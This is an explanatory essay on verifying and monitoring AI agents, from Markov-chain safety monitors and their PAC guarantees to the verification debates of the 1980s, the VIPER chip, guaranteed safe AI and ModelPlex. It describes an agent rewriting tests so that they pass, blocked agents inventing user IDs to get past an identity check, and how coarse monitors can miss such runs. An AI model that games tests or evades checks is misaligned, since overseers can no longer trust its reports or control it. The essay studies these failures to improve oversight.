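Someone first chooses a few predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any moment. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for more than ten minutes". Each combination of true and false values is one state of the chain, so three predicates give at most eight states. A program converts every recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts the transitions. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, which gives a probability of 16.8%.

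A transition that never occurred in the recordings may still be possible. The method therefore adds one imaginary observation to each transition that the designer has not ruled out:

P(i → j) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number observed out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different transitions permitted from i. If four transitions are permitted from a state with 184 observed transitions, one that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%.

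While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and the chain's probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

### How many runs the guarantee needs

The method comes with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. With enough data, the chain's probability of staying safe is within ε of the true probability, except for a chance of at most δ that the recorded runs were unrepresentative by bad luck. For this, every state i must have been visited often enough:

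nᵢ ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²].

In this formula, δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest difference between 1/2 and any observed transition frequency out of state i. B measures how strongly small errors in individual transitions can affect the final probability. Suppose the chain has four states, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, B is 1, and a state leads to two others equally often. Then m is 0, and the formula requires about 300 visits to that state. If B were 10, it would require about 30,000.

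For the household agent, Wang and Wei calculate that the full guarantee needs between 530 and roughly 100,000 runs. For self-driving cars, B is at least ten million because a car stays in the same state for long periods, so the full guarantee would need too many runs to be practical. Wang and Wei therefore drop the imaginary observations and settle for a weaker guarantee about one property, which needs 185 to 1,016 runs. But a standard bound also requires 185 runs to estimate a single failure rate to within 0.1 by running the agent and counting failures. The chain adds a separate prediction for each state along the way.

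The experiments used only 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to any of the published results. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

### Warnings and their cost

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that contains no LLM. With the threshold θ at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor gave the longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, but it also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

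The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. This is a much better tradeoff than stopping the agent, though in at least 38% of the warned runs, the agent avoided unsafe behavior but didn't complete the task.

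These results do not depend on the chain's accuracy, because Wang and Wei measured them on the agent itself. A chain that only triggers warnings can be wrong in many ways and still help, as long as someone tests the agent and monitor together, but the chain has to be right if someone analyzes it instead of the agent.

### A history that the chain forgets

The PAC guarantee assumes that the agent's behavior is a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei warn that the guarantee does not cover errors from predicates that leave out something important.

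Suppose a coding agent's chain has a state called "all tests pass". The agent can reach this state by fixing the code, after which the release never fails, or by rewriting the tests, after which the release fails 90% of the time. The predicates do not record which happened, so both histories lead to the same state.

In the recorded runs, 10% of the agents that reached this state had rewritten the tests. The chain's failure probability for the state is therefore

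0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 0% = 9%.

Customers then give the agent harder tasks, and it rewrites the tests half the time. The true failure probability is now

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 0% = 45%.

Recording more of the original runs doesn't help, because the estimate only gets closer to 9%. With ε at 0.1, a PAC guarantee based on a million such runs would put the failure probability below 19%.

The chain can mislead even if the customers' tasks are no harder than the recorded ones. It gives a 91% chance of staying safe, which is correct as an average over runs but wrong for every individual run. A monitor with θ at 0.9 therefore never steps in, even in runs where the agent rewrote the tests and the real chance of staying safe is 10%.

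If the merged histories behaved almost alike, the earlier total variation calculation would put a small bound on the model's error, but here their failure probabilities differ by 0.9. Adding a predicate for whether the agent has edited the tests fixes this, because the two histories then lead to different states, whose failure probabilities stay at 90% and 0% even when the tasks change. However, it is hard to know in advance which facts about the past will matter.

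### Looking for missing memory

Statistical tests can sometimes show that a chain leaves out history that affects the agent's next step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes TraceToChain, a tool that compares a chain based only on the current state with one that also uses the previous state. It selects the second chain only if the improvement in fit justifies the extra probabilities. For eight states plus success and failure, that can mean estimating 576 probabilities instead of 72, so a small set of runs may not reveal the dependence. The comparison also covers only one extra step. If the agent rewrote the software tests, ran them, and then wrote a summary, the rewrite may already be too far back to detect.

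On seven sets of traces produced under controlled conditions, the fitted chains' predictions of the chance of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. The runs used to check each chain came from the same set as the runs used to fit it, so the check could not show how a change in tasks would affect the predictions. The authors have not yet tried the tool on raw traces from standard benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

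A developer can use a chain that fits well to answer practical questions without further tests, such as how much a larger step limit would help. At each step, the earlier agent carries on with probability 90%, finishes with 9% and makes a bad deletion with 1%. It therefore finishes within ten steps 59% of the time and within twenty steps 79% of the time. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way at step 20 as at step 2, which may not be true once its context is full of earlier mistakes.

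Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) built a tool, *ATLAS*, to discover the missing states from the data. They recorded 20 runs of an AI hacking agent on each of 12 vulnerable machines. An LLM sorted the agent's commands and their results into categories, and an algorithm called Alergia arranged the runs in a tree. Alergia merges two points in the tree only if what happens after them looks similar. It can therefore keep two points separate even when they have the same label, as the coding example requires.

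Twenty runs would be too few for that example. In its standard form, Alergia keeps two points apart if the frequencies of some next event differ by more than

(1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and α is the accepted error rate. With 2 runs that rewrote the tests, 18 that did not, and α at 0.05, this limit is 1.28. Two frequencies can never differ by more than 1, so Alergia would always merge the points. With about 40 runs it would usually separate them, provided that the LLM had put editing a test and editing the code in different categories.

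Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their chains for explanation and advice, not for proofs. They tried four ways of turning the chains into hints for a much smaller model, and the best raised its successful attacks from 3 in 60 to 17 in 60.

Some methods make fewer assumptions by taking the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the chance that an agent breaks a security rule when the monitor relies on detectors that sometimes fail. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of cases. The chance of a leak is 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they miss the same cases. The upper bound holds whatever the correlation, but the detectors' error rates still have to be right for the data the agent will encounter.

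### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Markov chains learned from runs ignore the network entirely. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to derive a simple model from the network's own calculation. A weighted automaton has a matrix for each token. It reads a text by multiplying the matrices in order,

ν · M(w₁) · M(w₂) ⋯ M(wₙ) · τ,

where ν and τ are fixed lists of numbers, and the result is the text's score. Computer scientists have long known how to compare and analyze such machines.

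The derivation covers a transformer with one layer. Its first step is to rewrite attention as a recurrence, a calculation that reads one token at a time and updates a small memory. At position n, attention computes a weighted average of values from the tokens so far,

hₙ = Σᵢ vᵢ·exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(qₙ·kᵢ),

where the "query" qₙ comes from the latest token, and each token i supplies a "key" kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The recurrence keeps a running total of the weights and a running average of the values. (The paper's formulas divide by the total twice, which seems to be a slip.)

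The weights all depend on qₙ, so the recurrence needs the last token's query before it reads the first token. Suppose two tokens have values 1 and 0. A query that weights them 3 and 1 gives an average of 0.75, and a query that weights them 1 and 3 gives 0.25. A machine that has stored only the total weight of 4 and the average of 0.75 cannot compute 0.25 when the next token brings the second query. The construction therefore gives a different machine for each query rather than one machine that works at every position.

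This problem can be fixed for the network in the paper because its query depends only on the latest token. A single machine could keep a separate running total and average for every token in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and lists of 768 numbers, the machine's memory would hold about 39 million numbers. The fix doesn't work for a network with several layers, because queries after the first layer depend on the whole text so far.

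The second step, which turns the recurrence into an automaton, takes far more computation. It fills a table with one row and one column for every text up to a chosen length, and each entry requires a run of the recurrence. For texts of up to two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. At a billion runs per second, filling it would take 200 years. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially with the length of the text. They suggest sampling the table or exploiting patterns in attention, but they have not tried the method on a real transformer.

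### Verdicts on shortened records

Leaving out details can also change a judgment about a single run. Developers often have an LLM check an agent's work, and the checker may see only part of the record. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took about 2,200 items from four benchmarks of agent runs and hid part of each record in one of three ways. They replaced several tool calls with a single higher-level action, hid steps as if another agent had done them, or replaced the early history with a marker.

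Seven LLMs judged the full and shortened records, using four procedures. On average, 31.0% of the verdicts that were correct on the full record became wrong or missing when tool calls were combined, 30.9% when steps seemed to be delegated and 20.3% when the early history was missing. With combined tool calls, judges that answered directly almost always gave a verdict, and gave a wrong one in 15.8% of cases. Judges that first had to assess whether the visible evidence was sufficient gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%. The second procedure leads to more wrong or missing verdicts overall, but it may be safer, because a developer who gets no verdict knows to look at the full record.

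Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking again about the same shortened record recovered 22% to 33% of the lost verdicts, so part of the loss is due to inconsistency in the judges. Restoring only the order of the actions and the names of the tools recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. Much of the important evidence is therefore in what the agent passed to its tools and what the tools returned, which a chain built from a few predicates mostly leaves out.

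A better judge cannot fully solve this problem. If a safe run and an unsafe run look identical once shortened, any judge that gives both the same verdict is wrong about one of them.

### Writing the rules down correctly

A chain that matches the agent perfectly still has to be checked against the right rule. People usually write safety rules in plain language, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes translating them into logic as the main bottleneck. The clearest figures come from a benchmark in which LLMs translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid files 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its files had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. The benchmark tested old models on planning problems, so its results are weak evidence of how well current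 models would translate safety rules.

The survey also found little work on probabilistic models of LLM agents. ProbGuard is the only example among the 38 studies, although the survey mentions others that its search missed or excluded. It found no approach that is sound, handles long and open-ended tasks, and also leaves the agent useful.

A chain learned from runs recorded before a monitor was installed may also miss how the agent reacts to being blocked. In one study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two small open models in customer-service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented user IDs to get past the identity check. Nobody has replicated these figures, but if agents commonly try something new when blocked, developers would have to record new runs with the monitor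 switched on and learn the chain from those.

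## Can a proof cover a physical machine or the world around it?

Engineers can write down a program or a network's weights exactly and compare them with a formal model, but they cannot do this with a physical chip or with the roads, patients and customers that a system affects. Philosophers and computer scientists argued in the 1980s about whether a proof could cover such things at all. The argument has returned because some AI safety researchers hope to prove limits on the harm an AI system can do in the physical world.

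### The model between the computer and the world

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought that proving the software correct would not have prevented the false alarm, because designers who had not thought of the moon would also have left it out of the specification.

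Smith's explanation is that designers work only with a model of the world, and write both the program and the specification in the model's terms. Many traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by the metal in them, so they often miss bicycles. A correctness proof shows that the program agrees with the specification, but it does not compare the model with the street. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

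He also gives a small example of a faulty specification. A program must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both versions could come with valid proofs, but running each one once reveals the mistake.

Smith thought that people trust most programs because those programs have long worked in actual use. A proof can add to this experience but not replace it. Simulations cannot replace it either, because programmers build them from the same model, so they will have the same omissions. He was especially worried about missile defense because nobody could test such a system in a real nuclear war.

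Smith showed that a proof cannot guarantee that a model fits the world. How well models fit varies widely, and his argument does not measure this. He distinguished warehouse stocks and flight paths, which people can model fairly well, from negotiations between hostile countries.

### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. But a running program causes physical events, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

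Ten researchers replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he had attacked a parody, because verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had made such a promise. Hoare had written in 1969 that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone.

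*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, by the logician Jon Barwise, still seems to be the best account of the dispute. Barwise treats verification as applied mathematics. A verifier proves a theorem about a mathematical model of a computer, and the theorem applies to the real computer to the extent that the model fits it. Physicists and bridge builders depend on the same kind of fit. Barwise calls forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and he suspected that some verification researchers had committed it.

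Barwise had quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", and a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out the omission. Barwise replied that these words are ambiguous too. If "environment" means a physical machine in a room, Fetzer is right that no proof can cover it. If it means a mathematical description of that machine, a proof can cover it, but the proof is only as useful as the description is accurate.

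On this account, Fetzer was right that there is no guarantee, but that doesn't mean verification achieves little. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, observes that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has had dramatic effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary.

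Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim that nobody can ever verify a running program. If a specification is true whatever happens, a one-step proof shows that any real program on any real computer meets it. But such a specification rules nothing out, and ruling out a physical event still requires a premise about how the machine behaves.

Barwise also distinguishes a correct program from a correct computer system. Verifying a program requires a good model of the computer, and such models are better than most because people built computers and know how they work. Verifying a whole system also requires a model of its surroundings and users, including what the users believe and whether they can handle a mouse accurately. Barwise considers these much harder to model than the solar system. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten researchers who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took a similar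 view. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent.

### The VIPER microprocessor

While this argument was going on, a British defense laboratory was promoting a chip with a claimed proof. John Cullyer and two colleagues had designed VIPER for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it very simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it stop if it detected an error. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes how they planned to connect a specification of VIPER to its logic gates through two descriptions in between. By 1989 the evidence for each link was as follows:

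| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Designers' intentions and the top-level specification | Human judgment |
| Specification and "major-state machine", which lists the steps of each instruction | Machine-checked proof with over a million inferences |
| Specification and "block model", which shows the main components | Partial proof with over 7 million inferences |
| Block model and logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks |
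| Logic gates and physical chip | Manufacture by two companies with different processes |

Avra Cohn of Cambridge University constructed the machine-checked proofs. Her paper *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains how little even the finished proof established. Both descriptions in that proof used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never looked inside it, so the proof would still have gone through if VIPER added numbers wrongly. For the block model, Cohn worked out what every instruction does but did not complete the comparison with the specification. The specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when memory fails to respond, so no proof against it could cover those events.

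Cohn found minor errors in the specification and the major-state machine that were not in the chips, which shows how loosely the models and the chips were connected. Manufacturers were already making the chips when she began, and they seem to have worked from different documents. The chips could therefore also have contained errors that were not in the models. Cohn herself mistakenly swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic, and she derived plausible results from the faulty version before she happened to notice.

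Cohn concluded that a proof can only be about descriptions of a designer's intention or a physical chip, not the intention or the chip itself. She asked people who call a device "verified" to state which descriptions they compared, what those descriptions leave out and what they assume. The sellers of the VIPER chip did not do this. One advertisement claimed a proof that the chip conformed to its specification, which Cohn was willing to attribute to imprecise wording. Another claimed a proof that the chip's logic-gate design conformed to the specification. She wrote that this claim could be called false because, as far as she knew, nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level.

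NASA then commissioned a review from Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who accepted only the first of Cohn's proofs as formal. They described the chip as "intensively simulated and informally checked". According to MacKenzie, Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft. In January 1991 Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to sell VIPER products, sued the Ministry of Defence. Charter alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, and Charter went into liquidation before a judge could rule on what counts as a proof.

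Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, later defended a broader use of the word "proof". He argued that if only a machine-checkable derivation is a proof, then most of mathematics is unproved. He has a point, but it doesn't justify the advertisement, because even an informal proof has to cover every case, and Brock and Hunt found no proof that the checks on the logic gates did. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard that distinguishes "Formal Proof" from "Rigorous Argument".

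Nobody had found an error in the VIPER chips by the time of the lawsuit. They sold badly mainly because they were slow and customers preferred familiar processors, even ones with known bugs.

Engineers can now prove much more of the middle of this chain, as in *Granite*, but the first and last rows of the table still depend on judgment and testing.

### A proof about a model of the world

In 2024 Dalrymple and others proposed a much more ambitious use of proofs, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model would cover demand, weather and power lines, and the specification might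 limit the chance of a blackout.

The proposal is consistent with Smith, because its guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model. The proposal's advantage is that people have to write the model down, so they can criticize it. Most AI developers today have no explicit model of how their systems affect the world.

The world model also has to represent uncertainty about itself. Dalrymple started a research program along these lines at ARIA, a British government agency. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* sets out the program's current plan, which calls for representing two kinds of uncertainty. With *Bayesian* uncertainty, people assign a probability to each candidate model and average over the models. With *Knightian* uncertainty, they have no basis for such probabilities, so they keep a set of candidates and prove the result for the worst one.

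Suppose a delivery robot has a 0.1% chance of hurting someone according to one model of how pedestrians behave, 0.5% according to a second and 4% according to a third. If experts give the models probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the average risk is

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.395%.

With a limit of 1%, the robot passes. If nobody can justify the experts' probabilities, the only safe bound is 4% and the robot fails. The worst case is more trustworthy, but a developer who includes enough frightening candidates can never deploy anything.

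Both calculations cover only the models on the list. The designers of the station at Thule could have used either calculation and still had no model on their list that included the moon.

### Dickson's objections

Later in 2024, Dickson published a critique with five objections to guaranteed safe AI and to an earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro, who had made stronger claims.

Dickson first argues that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the world. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Proponents already say that their proofs are relative to a model, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can build a good enough model. Dickson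 accepts that models could give rough estimates of failure rates, but considers these much less interesting than a guarantee. That seems too dismissive, because a regulator could learn a lot from a proved bound with its assumptions written out, even if some of the assumptions are doubtful.

Dickson's next objection is that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders of the approach reply that they want to check narrower questions. For example, a DNA synthesizer could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but it doesn't help with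 a new virus, which was the case Dickson described. It is also hard to think of a narrow substitute for a proof that a chatbot will not mislead people, because even a true statement can mislead out of context.

The third objection is that even a perfect model of the body would need detailed data about a particular body to start from. When Google's researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this problem only in a footnote. Engineers can often avoid needing such data by proving a result for a range of starting conditions, as in sound over-approximation. An elevator's designer does not need to know what each passenger weighs, only that the brakes hold any load up to a limit. But nobody knows which ranges would be both wide enough to include every human body and narrow enough for a useful proof about a virus.

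Fourth, Dickson expected AI's help to come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but doubted that anything short of superintelligence would help much with models and specifications. Progress since then has been very fast. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the past year was more capable than he had expected. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are impressive evidence that AI has become better at finding proofs, as Dickson accepted it would. They are weaker evidence about modeling, because a processor is far easier to describe than a body. Dickson also argued that human-level AI would merely add experts to fields where people have already spent millions of hours. He probably underrated what a very large number of fast experts could do, although they would still have to wait for experimental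 results.

Dickson's last objection is that someone who buys a DNA synthesizer with a proof cannot easily tell whether the machine they received is the one in the proof, with no extra wires or defects. Checking is even harder for someone who uses a chatbot over the internet. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. Hardware attestation helps only if the hardware is what its maker claims. Ammann now lists this among the program's open problems, writing that an outsider needs good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in question.

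Dickson's second and third objections therefore seem the most serious, and they apply mainly to open-ended harms. They are much weaker against a proposal to verify a lock, a power-grid controller or a machine that must refuse a fixed list of requests.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million program originally aimed to show AI systems controlling physical equipment under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 both aims had changed. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the program now concentrates on making society more resilient.

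In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialized AI for the program, because Dalrymple expected ordinary models to soon gain most of the same abilities. It moved the £18 million into software tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though existing projects will finish. The main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The program ends in 2027.

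ARIA has thus moved toward the kind of system for which Dickson thought verification works best, though its reasons differ from his. It says that attacks by AI-assisted hackers are an urgent problem and that researchers get results faster in computing. Ammann's plan still covers the physical world. It includes mathematics for systems that combine software, physical motion and neural networks, and software that checks whether new observations fit the world model.

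### Checking the model while the system runs

Mitsch and Platzer had already developed such a check for physical systems in *ModelPlex* (2014). ModelPlex starts with a proof that a controller keeps a machine safe in a model that includes the machine's physics. It then derives a formula from the model that relates one set of measurements to the next, and the running system evaluates this formula at every step. If the formula holds, the model allows that step. If it holds at every step, then by induction the model allows the whole run, so the safety theorem applies to it. This resembles trace checking, but it happens during the run, early enough to respond if a check fails.

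A water tank, like one that Mitsch and Platzer use as an example, shows what the checks involve. Suppose the tank overflows at 100 cm. Every 10 seconds the controller reads the level x and chooses a rate f, in centimeters per second, at which the level should change. In the model, the level after t seconds is x + f·t, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision if

x + 10f ≤ 100.

A *controller monitor* checks each command before it takes effect. For example, at 90 cm, f can be at most 1, so if the controller outputs 1.5, the monitor blocks the command and substitutes a safe one. Nobody has to verify the controller itself, which could be a neural network.

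A *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the tank behaved as the model predicted. If the controller chose 0.5, the level should be 95 cm after 10 seconds. A reading of 97 cm means that something the model leaves out is affecting the level, such as rain or a leaking valve. The tank has not overflowed, but the theorem no longer applies, so the system switches to a fallback that closes the inlet and opens a drain.

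This check can come too late, because the reading might be 103. A *prediction monitor* therefore leaves room for a disturbance of limited size. If unexpected inflow can raise the level by at most 0.3 cm per second, the controller has to satisfy

x + 10(f + 0.3) ≤ 100.

At 90 cm, it can then choose at most 0.7. Even if the disturbance begins right after a reading, the level is at most 100 cm at the next reading, and the fallback starts before the tank overflows.

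The fallback drain must remove water at least as fast as the unexpected inflow adds it, and it must open quickly because the calculation above leaves no time for a slow one. The fallback also must not rely on whatever has just failed. Closing the inlet is useless if the inlet valve is stuck. Some systems have no simple safe state. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop the way a car usually can. Mitsch and Platzer can prove that a fallback is safe only if the real system departs from the model by no more than a known limit. If the inflow is larger than anyone allowed for, the fallback may still help, but this is not guaranteed.

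The sensors have to measure every quantity in the formula, often enough and with a known maximum error. If each reading may be off by 1 cm, a tank that reads 90 may be at 91, and the highest safe rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The model monitor also becomes less sensitive. After a reading of 90 and a rate of 0.5, the true level should be between 94 and 96, so a working sensor could show anything from 93 to 97, and a reading of 97 is no longer evidence of rain. If a broken sensor sticks at 90, the monitor will detect the fault while the tank should be filling, but not while the controller is holding the level steady. A second sensor of a different type would help.

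ModelPlex answers part of Smith's objection, because the running system keeps comparing the model with the world. It suits power grids and vehicles, whose important quantities are measurable. An LLM agent monitor such as ProbGuard has to rely on probabilities estimated from past runs instead of a proved model. Some of the harms that worry Dickson have neither a sensor nor a fallback. For example, no instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer has misled someone, and a virus can't be recalled after its release.
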